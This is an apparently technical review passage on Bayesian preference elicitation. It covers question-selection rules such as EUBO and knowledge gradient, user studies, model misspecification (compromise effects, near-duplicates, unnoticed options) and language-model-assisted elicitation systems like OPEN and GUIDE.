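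Astudillo and colleagues also studied what happens over many questions. If the system always asks about the pair with the highest EUBO, expected regret after n questions is o(1/n), which means that it falls faster than 1/n. Their argument tracks the system's uncertainty about how the person would rank the options:

1. Each question reduces this uncertainty, on average, by at least a fixed multiple of the probability that the current recommendation is wrong.
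2. The uncertainty is finite at the start and can't fall below zero, so these probabilities have a finite sum, however many questions the system asks.
3. Expected regret is at most a fixed multiple of the same probability, so it has a finite sum too. Since it never rises from one question to the next, it must fall faster than 1/n.

The theorem covers only pairs from a finite option set. The proof's bound on the sum grows roughly as N² × log N for N options, so it gives no guarantee for a continuous space.

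### How expected improvement can fail

Many researchers borrowed a rule called expected improvement from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Let I be the highest posterior mean among the options shown so far. The rule picks the slate with the highest expected value of max(0, utility of the best option on the slate − I). It avoids options whose utility is already known, which is sensible when a system can measure utility directly. When the system learns from comparisons, though, those options are useful because other options can be judged against them.

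Astudillo and colleagues prove that the rule can fail forever, using an example with four options. The table shows it with specific probabilities.

| Case | Probability | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.15 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.35 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 0.35 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The person has already compared options 1 and 2. Option 2 is the best recommendation, with a utility of 0, and options 3 and 4 each have an expected utility of −0.3. Expected improvement gives "3 or 4?" a score of 0.3 and "2 or 3?" a score of 0.225, so the system asks about 3 and 4. The answer helps separate A from B and C from D, but it can't show whether options 3 and 4 are both better than option 2 or both worse. The system keeps asking the same question and recommending option 2, and its expected regret stays at 0.3.

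Under EUBO, the question "3 or 4?" scores −0.05 and "2 or 3?" scores 0.225. One noiseless answer to "2 or 3?" lowers expected regret to 0.075.

A company that wants to improve on a familiar product is in a similar position. To simulate this situation, the researchers started a seven-dimensional test with many comparisons between one good option and random others. The expected improvement method stalled, while EUBO made steady progress.

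### Slates of two, four and six

Astudillo and colleagues tested qEUBO on six problems with four to seven dimensions. One was the fire animation, for which people had compared 100 pairs of random fires and a model fitted to their answers simulated the user. Another used real preferences over 100 kinds of sushi, and a third was the design of a car cab. Each run began with four random questions per dimension, followed by 150 chosen ones, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 or 100 runs.

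With pairs, qEUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except the car cab problem. Expected improvement usually did about as well early on but then stopped improving. The researchers also varied the noise on three problems, so that simulated users erred on 10%, 20% or 30% of comparisons between random pairs of very good options. qEUBO's advantage was largest at the lowest noise level, as the theory predicts.

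Slates of four reached a given regret in fewer questions than pairs did, while going from four to six brought a smaller and less consistent gain. Siivola and colleagues had earlier found little benefit from slates larger than two. The tests did not measure the effort each question takes, and a slate of four requires a person to watch four fires instead of two.

Choosing a question with qEUBO took 7 to 12 seconds on average, compared with 6 to 9 for expected improvement and 13 to 25 for a rule based on information gain. The person doesn't have to wait that long, because the system can prepare the next question for each possible answer while the person is deciding.

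### The exact value of a noisy comparison

EUBO ignores mistakes. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found a way to account for them without further approximation. "Knowledge gradient" is the usual name in this field for choosing questions by expected value of information (EVOI). Researchers had considered it intractable for comparisons, because the posterior after another noisy answer isn't normal. But calculating EVOI requires only the mean of that posterior, and the mean has a formula. If the person picks x over y, the new expected utility of any option z is

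μ_z + [φ(t)/Φ(t)] × Cov(u(z), u(x) − u(y)) / s

where s = √(Var(u(x) − u(y)) + σ²) and t = (μ_x − μ_y)/s.

Under the probit model, the person picks x over y when u(x) − u(y) plus a normal error is positive. This sum and u(z) are jointly normal, so an existing formula gives the mean of u(z) when the sum is positive. The probability that the person picks x is Φ(t). The system can therefore compute everything except the best z after each answer, which it has to search for.

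Suppose the only two options have independent standard normal utilities. Before the question, each has an expected utility of 0, so t = 0 and the ratio φ(t)/Φ(t) is 0.798. The covariance between u(x) and u(x) − u(y) is 1. Without noise, s = √2, and the chosen option's expected utility rises to 0.798/√2 = 0.564. With σ = 1, s = √3, and it rises to 0.461. These figures are also the EVOI of the question, because the system recommends the chosen option. EUBO is 0.564 in both cases, so it equals the EVOI without noise but overestimates it when σ = 1.

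The difference matters more when the options are close together. The next table returns to the dial with ℓ = 0.2 and compares two possible first questions.

| Positions compared | EUBO | EVOI without noise | EVOI with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.457 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.489 | 0.213 |

If the person prefers 0.5 to 0.4, utility is probably rising in that direction, and the best recommendation is about 0.65, which the person hasn't seen. EUBO leaves out this gain because it counts only the utilities of the two options shown. But people can't reliably tell apart two nearly equal options, so noise removes more than half the value of the close comparison and less than a fifth of the value of the distant one.

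Wu and Gardner choose a question by optimising four points at once: the two options to show and the recommendation that would follow each answer. Vendrov and colleagues had already set up their search over free vectors this way.

The tests used six standard mathematical functions of two to seven dimensions, with 20 runs of 100 chosen comparisons each. When simulated users erred on 10% of comparisons among the best 1% of options, the exact method beat every rival, including EUBO, on five of the six functions. At a 30% error rate, it still beat nearly all the rivals. An expected improvement rule designed for direct measurements was also competitive, so the failure in the four-option example is a risk rather than the usual outcome.

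Wu and Gardner also report a case in which EUBO did better, a two-dimensional function with noiseless answers. After 50 questions, its regret was 0.0182, compared with 0.0191 for the exact method. Once both methods had found the right region, EUBO compared options very close to the estimated best one, while the exact method kept its options further apart because its formula assumed noise of σ = 1. The difference is tiny, but it illustrates a general weakness of the exact method, whose formula is exact only if the assumed noise is right. The posterior it starts from is also an approximation.

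### Updating after every answer

Ryzhov uses the same formula to update the posterior itself, along with a matching formula for the covariances. After each answer, the system replaces the posterior with a Gaussian process that has the correct mean and covariances, then uses it as the prior for the next answer. Guo and Sanner's method for linear utility worked similarly but discarded the covariances. Ryzhov's update takes about as much computation as one after a direct measurement of utility, while the Laplace and variational methods have to refit all the answers.

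Each replacement introduces a small error. In the two-option example with σ = 1, the expected utility of the better option must still be 0.564 after the answer, because the two possible answers are mirror images of each other. The replacement bell curve gives 0.577, about 2% too high. The next update starts from this curve, so errors could build up.

Ryzhov proves that approximation errors needn't prevent learning. In his method, DOVE, the system first picks a pair of options expected to greatly reduce uncertainty. It then decides at random whether to ask about that pair or about two points on the line between them. Distant pairs are more informative, but close ones limit the accumulated error. Regret then tends to zero even in a continuous space, which nobody had proved for this kind of step-by-step approximation.

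### Dimensions and answers in place of N

The number of answers, n, and the number of dimensions, d, limit these methods, none of which depends on the number of options, N.

The Laplace approximation works with a matrix that has one row for each option shown, or up to 2n rows for n answers about pairs, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of rows. At a billion steps per second, a hundred answers take less than a hundredth of a second (about eight million steps), and ten thousand take more than two hours (about eight trillion). One person will never give that many answers, but a company could easily collect them by pooling answers from many people. Variational methods avoid most of this computation by summarising the function at a fixed number of reference points. With 200 points, as in Wu and Gardner's tests, one pass over ten thousand answers takes less than a second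 at that speed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still considers Gaussian processes poorly suited to very large problems, because they need more time and memory as n and d grow.

The number of settings mainly affects how many answers a person has to give. With a length scale of 0.2, an answer gives information about roughly a fifth of each setting's range. Dividing each range into fifths gives 25 regions for two settings, 3,125 for five and almost ten million for ten.

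Ryzhov's guarantee shows the same pattern. It depends on ν, which describes how smooth the utility function is. For one common family of kernels, and ignoring logarithms, the guaranteed regret shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(ν − d/2)/(2ν + d))

The best known guarantee for direct measurements has ν in place of ν − d/2. For ν = 5, the table shows the factor by which the number of answers or measurements must increase to halve the guaranteed regret.

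| Dimensions | Comparisons | Direct measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 64 | 8 |
| 8 | about 260,000 | 12 |

With ten or more dimensions, there is no guarantee for comparisons at this smoothness. These figures are for the worst case, and a practical system may do much better. Ryzhov leaves open whether a better proof could narrow the gap between the two columns. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives a different regret bound, which depends on the number of rounds and the maximum information the answers could provide under the chosen kernel. That maximum also grows with the number of dimensions.

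### Searching near a good option

Earlier attempts at high-dimensional problems mostly assumed that only a few combinations of settings affect the person's utility. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, drop this assumption and search only near a good option. They adapted three methods from ordinary Bayesian optimisation:

- TuRPBO draws new options from a box around the best option so far. The box grows after several new options in a row beat the best one, and shrinks after several in a row lose to it.
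- GIPBO uses d comparisons to estimate which direction is uphill from the current option, then takes a step that way.
- PrefSQP also estimates how the slope changes, which lets it predict where the top of the hill is. It then picks a point on the line towards it.

In each test, a method could make ten comparisons per dimension. On random functions with 8 to 96 dimensions, the local methods did best when utility varied sharply over short distances. On very smooth functions, they could get stuck at a poor local maximum when they started from only two random options, and global search did better. TuRPBO was the most reliable of the three because its box starts out wide.

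Menn and colleagues also tuned the controllers of two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 parameters. They first tried five random controllers per parameter and started from the best one. TuRPBO found the best final controllers, but the local methods tried fewer bad ones, which is an advantage if each trial is costly or uncomfortable. Without the initial random search, purely local methods were less reliable.

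A full run on a 64-dimensional function took 4,921 seconds with qEUBO, 3,162 with TuRPBO and 2,918 with PrefSQP. That is roughly eight seconds per comparison for qEUBO and five for the other two. GIPBO took more than four hours on 32 dimensions, but a version of it that compares random nearby options took 12 seconds.

Local search therefore makes these problems manageable when a simulator answers the comparisons, as it did throughout the study, but not when a person does. Ten comparisons per dimension comes to 1,020 for the larger robot, after 510 random trials. Someone adjusting a hearing aid could not answer that many, so tuning by one person's comparisons still depends on having few settings or a good starting point.

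### Combining comparisons with measurements

Many design problems involve both slow experiments and a person's preferences. Testing a car design for safety takes time, and the engineer judges the results on several measures. If the elicitation system could only ask about designs it had already tested, the engineer would have to wait for every experiment.

Lin and colleagues separate the two tasks. One Gaussian process predicts a design's outcomes, and another represents how much the engineer values them. The engineer can then compare predicted outcomes without waiting for a test. To avoid questions about impossible cars, the system samples a plausible mapping from designs to outcomes, then finds the pair of outcomes with the highest EUBO among those achievable under that sample. When it instead chose from all combinations of outcomes within fixed limits, it wasted questions on unachievable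 ones.

In simulations where users made mistakes on 10% of comparisons, this method usually came closest to the result of a search that used the true utility function. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch of experiments worked about as well as asking 25 after each of three batches, so one session with the engineer may be enough.

Experts can also help predict a quantity that an experiment could measure, such as the strength of a material. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) treats an expert's comparisons as noisy evidence about that quantity. At each step, the system computes the EVOI of the best experiment and of the best comparison, using an extended version of Wu and Gardner's formula for the comparison. It divides each EVOI by the cost of the action and takes the action with the higher ratio.

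The next table shows how the balance changes with cost for a six-dimensional function and a budget of 150 units. The last column gives the utility of the final recommendation as a fraction of the maximum.

| Cost of an experiment | Cost of a comparison | Budget spent on comparisons | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0.983 |
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 0.988 |
| 5 | 1 | 30% | 0.986 |
| 20 | 1 | 41% | 0.860 |

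Final utility is lower in the last row because the remaining budget covers only about four experiments. At a cost ratio of five to one, comparisons made up 95% of the actions in the first quarter of the budget and 4% in the last. Comparisons find the right region using little of the budget, but a yes-or-no answer gives little information about small differences between the best options. Methods that used only comparisons improved quickly and then levelled off, and they fell further behind in higher dimensions. When the expert's answers were very noisy, the system mostly switched to experiments.

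The method assumes that the expert's judgments follow the quantity being measured, apart from random errors. If the expert has a consistent misconception, the method treats it as random error.

All these methods also assume that a person has one utility function. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) allows for several, since an engineer might put cost first in some comparisons and safety first in others. Its method learns how common each set of priorities is and what trade-offs it implies. Some questions help identify which set the person is using, and others refine the trade-offs within one set. In tests on artificial problems and a chemical process design, the method found better designs than those that assumed a single utility function.

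The system still recommends the design with the highest average utility over all the sets. Of the four laptops in the earlier example, it would recommend one of the two compromise laptops to a person who edits video half the time and travels the other half. To recommend a specialised laptop, it would need information about what the person plans to do with the laptop.

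## Tests with people, and what happens when the model of choice is wrong

Almost all the evidence on how elicitation scales to large option sets comes from simulated people who answer according to a response model, usually the logistic one. Simulations are good for comparing methods of choosing questions, because a researcher can repeat the interview hundreds of times and change only the method. But they can't show how well the response model describes real people, who get bored, overlook options and change their minds.

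Some simulations test a method when its assumptions about people are wrong. Sauré and Vielma's *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* replaces the polyhedron of possible weights with a bell curve, and its questions beat polyhedral ones even when the prior is centred on the wrong average. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, simulated people made logistic errors while the system assumed a constant error rate. The assumed rate hardly affected accuracy unless it implied almost random answers or almost no errors. But these simulated people still had fixed weights and linear utility. The same is true of much recent work. Wei and colleagues, for example, test their 2026 method only numerically, including on a problem of pricing wireless headsets.

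Researchers can't compute regret for real people, so they check whether the estimated weights predict choices left out of the estimation and whether the estimates stay the same when the person answers again later.

### Wine drinkers in three countries

In 2004, Toubia and colleagues gave adaptive polyhedral questions to 354 people who were choosing between executive education programmes. The study showed that the method worked on a live website but didn't test whether the estimated weights predicted later choices.

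The first such test involved 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each wine had five features with four possible values each, such as the type of closure and the price range, which gives 1,024 possible wines. Everyone answered two sets of ten questions, with four wines per question. One set was adaptive and the other was fixed in advance. They then ranked six wines, and most had a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case of one they had ranked highly. (For legal reasons, the Australians' choices were hypothetical.)

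The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. One group answered the questions in the first two rows, and another group answered those in the last two.

| Questions | Australia and New Zealand | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Polyhedral, ignoring errors | 0.468 | not tested |
| Fixed balanced design | 0.430 | not tested |
| Polyhedral, allowing for errors | 0.483 | 0.300 |
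| Fixed design tuned on a pretest | 0.449 | 0.293 |

Adaptive questions raised the correlation by 0.03 to 0.04 in Australia and New Zealand but by less than 0.01 in the United States, where the fixed design did slightly better in one of the two panels. The first comparison is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.07). The second is significant outside the United States (p < 0.02) but not overall (p < 0.06). The panels came from different newsletters, so the difference between countries may not be due to nationality.

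How the researchers interpreted the answers mattered at least as much. A hierarchical Bayesian model reached an average correlation of 0.411 over all the questions, compared with 0.350 to 0.366 for the three versions of the simpler polyhedral estimate. A company with a fixed questionnaire may therefore gain more from a better statistical model than from adaptive questions.

Small differences in prediction can still affect a business decision. The sponsors wanted to know whether Americans would buy good wine with screw caps. With a $10 discount, the adaptive questions gave an estimated market share of 39.8%, and the fixed ones gave 44.3%. Nobody observed the real market share, so the study doesn't show which figure was closer.

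A second test supports adaptive questions more clearly. *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* describes questions designed to tolerate wrong answers. In its online experiment with 500 people, these questions outperformed existing adaptive questionnaires in most cases.

### Attitudes to risk and delay

Economists use adaptive questions to measure how people value gambles and delayed payments. In one online experiment, 125 people answered 16 adaptive questions about gambles, and 128 others answered standard lists of 35 pairs. Everyone had already said how much they would pay for eight other gambles. The adaptive answers predicted these amounts more accurately than the list answers did, and took about as long to collect. For delayed payments, answers to 20 adaptive questions predicted people's judgments as well as answers to 75 standard ones, and took less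 time to collect.

That experiment also avoided any wait between questions, because the researchers had already computed the best next question for every possible sequence of answers and stored the results in a table. Sixteen questions with two options each require 65,535 entries. This works for short questionnaires that use the same prior for everyone, but the table doubles in size with each extra question.

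Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, reported in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*. Their system keeps a posterior over a few parameters and picks the most informative next question. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a representative survey of 2,000 Americans with real money at stake, its estimates were also more accurate, more stable over time and quicker to collect. Stability is useful evidence because it can be measured without knowing the true parameters, but a method can be consistently wrong.

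An earlier paper on the same method, *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018), found that about half of Americans are loss tolerant, meaning they give losses less weight than equal gains. Previous studies, mostly of students and other laboratory volunteers, had found that a strong majority were loss averse. A system with a prior based on those studies would start with the wrong expectation for about half the population.

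These experiments are good evidence that adaptive questions can work with real people. They don't test large catalogues, where a system must learn dozens of weights and search thousands of items.

### When a third option changes the choice

Under the logistic model, adding an option to a slate doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky tested this in 1992 by asking people to choose between a $170 camera and a $240 one, and half chose each. When another group could also choose a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 one and 22% chose the $170 one. Psychologists call this shift toward the middle option the compromise effect.

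Another of their experiments showed the attraction effect. When people chose between $6 and an elegant pen, 36% took the pen. When the researchers added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%.

Differences in taste can't explain these results. If everyone picks the option with the highest utility, with or without random errors, adding an option can lower the share of people who choose each of the others but can't raise it.

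The compromise effect could be a particular problem for greedy search. In the five-item example, greedy search builds a slate of three by starting with x2, the initial recommendation, and adding x1 and x4. x2 lies between the other two on both features. Someone drawn to the middle option will choose x2 too often, and the system will treat this as evidence that its first recommendation was right.

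Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the attraction effect mostly disappeared when people saw or experienced the options instead of reading numbers about them. The effect may therefore be weaker in a system that shows photographs of flats than in one that shows a table of rents and floor areas. Pairwise comparisons keep a third option off the screen, although people may still remember options from earlier questions.

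### Near-duplicates

Similar options cause a different error. Suppose a person likes the city centre and the suburbs equally, and a slate shows one central flat and two almost identical suburban ones. The person may first choose between the centre and the suburbs and then, if they chose the suburbs, pick one of the two flats there at random. The logistic model treats the three flats as unrelated options.

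| Option | This person's choices | Logistic model, no preference | Logistic model, central flat better by 0.69τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flat | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Suburban flat 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Suburban flat 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The person's choices exactly match the last column, so the system learns a preference that doesn't exist. Its size is τ × log 2, or about 0.69τ. With m identical suburban flats, it would be τ × log m.

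More answers make the error worse. Suppose the system considers only the two logistic hypotheses in the table and initially gives each a probability of 50%. A central choice multiplies the odds in favour of the false preference by (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5, and a suburban choice multiplies them by (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, so one of each multiplies them by 1.125. If half the answers are central, the probability of the false preference reaches 76% after 20 answers, 95% after 50 and 99.7% after 100.

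This happens because a posterior only compares the hypotheses that the model allows. As answers accumulate, it concentrates on whichever hypothesis predicts them best, even if all the hypotheses are wrong. A narrow posterior therefore shows only that the model's other hypotheses fit the answers less well.

Choosing slates by their expected utility of selection (EUS) gives some protection against near-duplicates. If answers are noiseless, a near-duplicate adds almost nothing to a slate's EUS, so greedy search will normally pick another option. But this only works if the duplicates have similar features, and two editions of the same novel might have quite different learned coordinates if different groups of readers bought them.

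Another remedy is to change the response model. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a version of the logistic model that gives an option less weight when many others are similar to it. In the example, each suburban flat would count half as much, which gives the person's actual probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. To use this model, the designer has to decide which options count as similar.

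### Options the person didn't notice

A system can record which options it showed, but not which ones the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

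The same mistake can make an answer to a slate query wrong. In the five-item example, a person with w = 0.1 likes x3 best. Suppose the slate shows x1, x2 and x4. The person likes x1 best of these three, but overlooks it and chooses x2.

- If the system assumes that the person considered all three, it infers that w is between 0.466 and 0.667. It recommends x2, with a regret of 0.405.
- If it knows that the person considered only x2 and x4, it infers only that w is below 0.667. It recommends x1, with a regret of 0.028.

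Freedman and colleagues studied such errors in simulations of a robot that learns how to cross a grid with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrates the best route among those they consider, and the robot infers how much the person dislikes lava and delay. The researchers varied both the set of routes the person considered and the set the robot used for its inference. They ran 24 cases of each type of error and compared the robot's results with those it would have achieved using the person's true set of routes.

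| Robot's assumption about the options | Best option overall | Average added regret | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all the person's options and some extra ones | The person considered it | −0.04 | not given |
| Includes all the person's options and some extra ones | The person missed it | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| Includes some extra options but misses others | The person considered it | 0.00 | 1.17 |
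| Includes some extra options but misses others | The person missed it | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The median was zero for every type of error, so most mistakes did no harm. The worst results are in the last row, because there the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes. In one example, the person had only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a set in which every other route was shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted long routes and lava.

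If a person considers only the options on the screen, a slate query can produce only the errors in the first two rows. The error in the last row is a greater danger for systems that learn from purchases or other everyday behaviour, because people may have considered options that the system doesn't know about. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming a large set, to make the worst type of error less likely.

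They also prove that these errors can cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, A and B. If the robot does worse by assuming A when the person actually chose from B, it does better by the same amount when it assumes B and the person chose from A. If both cases are equally likely, the expected added regret is zero. Real oversights are less balanced, since people are more likely to miss the last item on a list than the first.

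The effect on confidence also varies. The wrong assumption makes the posterior too narrow in the five-item example, but in the simulations, robots that assumed too many options usually had posteriors that were too spread out. The grids were simple and most of the sets were random, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people's oversights cause serious harm. A designer can reduce the risk by shuffling the order of the options and asking people to open each one before they choose.

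### Preferences that form during the questions

All these models assume that the person's utility function exists before the first question. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in 1971 with pairs of gambles, one offering a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one. People often chose the gamble with the likely prize but set a higher price on the other. Of 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the likely prize. No single utility function gives both results, so a system based on choices and one based on prices would learn different preferences from the same person.

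People may also work out answers they didn't have before. When MBA students answered the adaptive questions about risk and delay, some took much longer than other groups and said they were calculating expected values. Their answers may reflect the method they used in the test more than how they would behave outside it.

In user studies by Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, people found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences affected which outcomes were desirable. This suggests that elicitation could have a different aim, to help people form a view they will still hold later. A system could show how its recommendation changes after each answer and let people correct earlier answers. It could also let them experience the options. In tests of a system that suggests highlighting options in PowerPoint, this made measurements of people's trade-offs more accurate but took longer.

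With fixed weights w, Bayes' rule gives the first answer as much influence as the last. If people learn what they want as they go, later answers should count for more. A designer can do this by widening the posterior slightly before each question, to allow for drift in the weights. The system then needs more answers to reach a given level of confidence, and it can't easily distinguish a change of mind from a mistake.

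Changing preferences also make experiments harder to interpret. The wine researchers put unrelated questions between the two sets and varied the order of the sets, so that neither method always benefited from practice. But predicting a choice made minutes later is a weaker test than predicting one made a month later, when the person may have forgotten their earlier reasoning.

### How adaptive questions can hide a wrong model

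If the model is right, choosing questions adaptively doesn't bias the posterior. Each answer depends only on the slate and the person's weights, so Bayes' rule needs no correction for how the system picked the slate. But the calculation must include all the information used to choose the questions, so the wine researchers used people's initial ratings of the features both to select questions and to estimate the weights. Sauré and Vielma cite work by Hauser and Toubia in which polyhedral questions showed no apparent bias of this kind.

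If the model is wrong, adaptive questioning can leave out the comparisons that would reveal the problem. Suppose five flats differ only in floor area: 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 square metres. The person likes 60 best and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. The system assumes that utility either rises or falls in a straight line with area, gives each equal probability, and allows for constant error with β = 0.1.

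The system first asks the person to choose between the 20- and 40-metre flats, and they choose the 40-metre one. The probability that larger is better rises to 90%, so the system recommends the 100-metre flat, which is one of the two worst for this person. Every further question now has zero expected value of information (EVOI). Even an answer in favour of a smaller flat would only bring the probability back to 50%, where all five flats have the same expected utility and changing the recommendation would gain nothing. A myopic system therefore stops after one question.

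A fixed questionnaire that compared each flat with the next larger one would get two answers favouring the larger flat and two favouring the smaller. An analyst could then see that a straight line doesn't fit.

*Feature Misspecification in Sequential Learning Problems* studies systems that wrongly assume a linear relationship and use it to decide what to sample next. It calls the general problem sample-selection endogeneity, and proposes a sampling principle that removes the harm as the number of samples grows large. This is useful for a company with thousands of customers, but less useful for learning about one person, who will answer only a few questions.

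Other researchers instead limit the error that a wrong model can cause. In *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) design tests that compare two versions of a product or service. Their design keeps the worst-case error of the estimated difference within a proven bound even if the model is wrong. These tests measure how a change affects a group of users, so the design doesn't directly solve the problem of learning one person's tastes.

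A simple safeguard is to ask a few random questions and leave the answers out of the estimation. The wine study ended each set with two of these. If the model predicts the answers much less accurately than its posterior implies, that is evidence that something is wrong. Two answers from one person are weak evidence, but two from each of a thousand people can reveal a serious fault. However, these questions do less than the others to improve each person's own recommendation.

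### The burden of larger slates

A choice among five options can give more information than a choice between two, but it takes more reading. Each question in the wine study showed four wines with five features each, so ten questions contained 200 feature values to read.

If the person makes no mistakes, one choice from a slate of k options gives at most log₂(k) bits of information. Per option read, that is at most 0.50 bits for pairs, 0.53 for slates of three, 0.46 for slates of five and 0.33 for slates of ten. By this measure, slates of three are slightly more efficient than pairs, and large slates are clearly less efficient.

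Mistakes can change whether a pair or a larger slate is the better question to ask. With a 10% error rate, an answer about a pair gives only 0.53 bits. An answer about a slate of five gives more than that as long as its error rate is below about 41%, assuming mistakes are spread evenly over the other four options. But if effort is proportional to the number of options, the slate gives more information per unit of effort only when its error rate is below about 17%.

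Survey evidence suggests that people make more errors when choices are more complex. Sebastián Caussade and colleagues varied the design of a travel survey in 2005 and found that the number of attributes had the largest effect on the randomness of people's choices, followed by the number of options. Showing fewer attributes may therefore help more than showing fewer options, which is an argument for the partial comparisons of Vendrov and colleagues.

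People may also refuse to answer. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) multiplies the information gain of each question by the estimated probability that someone will answer it. The system learns this probability separately for each slate size. With noiseless answers and equally likely options, a slate of ten gives 3.32 bits and a pair gives 1 bit, so the slate scores higher unless its response rate is less than about 30% of the pair's.

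This method accounts for missing answers but not for careless ones or the time people spend on a question. It also estimates the average preferences of a group, and its tests used only simulated respondents. How much effort an individual makes depends partly on what the question seems to be for. The people Pommeranz and colleagues studied didn't want to do extra work that seemed unnecessary. A shopper may happily read ten options if one of them might be worth buying, but lose patience with a pair shown only to improve the system's estimate.

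## 2024 to 2026: language models and options described in words

Every method so far needs each option as a list of numbers, such as the rent and floor area of a flat or the learned coordinates of a film. News articles, holiday plans and draft emails don't come with such a list. Before a system can learn utility weights for articles, somebody has to decide which features matter, measure them, and write questions about them that a person can answer.

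Some systems use a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, to name the features and word the questions, while a Bayesian model maintains the posterior and chooses what to ask. Others use the language model to supply the prior for a new user, or to do the inference as well.

### Features and wording

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built an early system of this kind, OPEN, to predict which news articles a person would rather read. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in three of its six steps:

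1. GPT-4 names ten features of a news article, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The system gives each feature's utility weight a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The curve is wider for features higher in the ranking.
3. It considers imaginary articles that each have exactly two of the ten features, and finds the pair with the highest information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns this pair into a question in ordinary English and writes an example for each option.
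5. After the answer, the system reweights its particles with the logistic model, fits a bell curve to them and draws new ones from it.
6. To predict a choice between real articles, GPT-4 scores each article on the ten features, and the system applies the utility weights it has learned.

Combining ten features two at a time gives 45 imaginary articles, which form 990 pairs, so the system can score every possible question. The language model has in effect reduced an unlimited supply of articles to a smaller problem than the one with 187 student rentals.

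About 40 people tested each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. The researchers scored each version by how much its predictions improved and how early the improvement came, and OPEN did best. GPT-4 made worse predictions than the Bayesian model from the same questions and answers, and the Bayesian model learned less when GPT-4 picked the pairs for the questions. Answers were much less useful when people saw lists of features instead of sentences, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

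GPT-4 could also ask open-ended questions, and it made better predictions from these than from pairwise comparisons. OPEN still predicted better, because its Bayesian model made better use of simple answers than GPT-4 did of detailed ones.

The participants also ranked the ten features. These rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned, which suggests that people find it easier to say what matters to them than how much it matters. But the study covered only one subject area, and different people tested each version. Much stronger models have also replaced GPT-4 since then, so the study's comparison of GPT-4 with a Bayesian model is mostly of historical interest.

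OPEN draws its features from GPT-4's general knowledge, and those features may not predict real choices. *GUIDE* instead takes its starting features and prior from data, which for investment portfolios is a national survey of American investors. A program searches the survey for patterns, such as a tendency for cryptocurrency owners to accept more risk, and a developer reviews each pattern before it can affect anyone's prior. During the conversation, a language model can propose more features, but the system accepts one only if it corresponds to measured properties of the portfolios.

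The system represents the posterior with 200 particles. It can ask about two portfolios, the relative importance of two features, or a possible rule, such as an upper limit on risk. It scores each question by how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. The language model words only the highest-scoring question, which keeps costs down.

The person can also describe their preferences in free text, for example by writing that they love volatility. The language model then gives each feature a positive or negative score, and the system converts the scores into a limited change in the particles' importance weights. Free text and choices therefore update the same posterior, but the designer largely decides how strongly a remark changes it, whereas a response model determines this for a choice between two options.

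The test used 75 portfolios and five simulated investors, each with a hidden linear utility function. A language model played each investor in 50 conversations. After one question, average regret was 0.278 with *GUIDE*, compared with 0.678 with OPEN and 0.651 with PEBOL, a system that learns about the options directly instead of through weights on features. After five questions, average regret with *GUIDE* had fallen to 0.038, more than 90% lower than with OPEN or PEBOL.

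A version limited to pairwise comparisons, but with the same prior and search for new features, started at 0.279, so varied questions did not produce this early lead. For two of the five investors, the pairwise version also finished with lower regret than the full system, whose recommendations fluctuated after the fifth question. The researchers think a late question of a rarely used type can disturb a posterior that already fits well.

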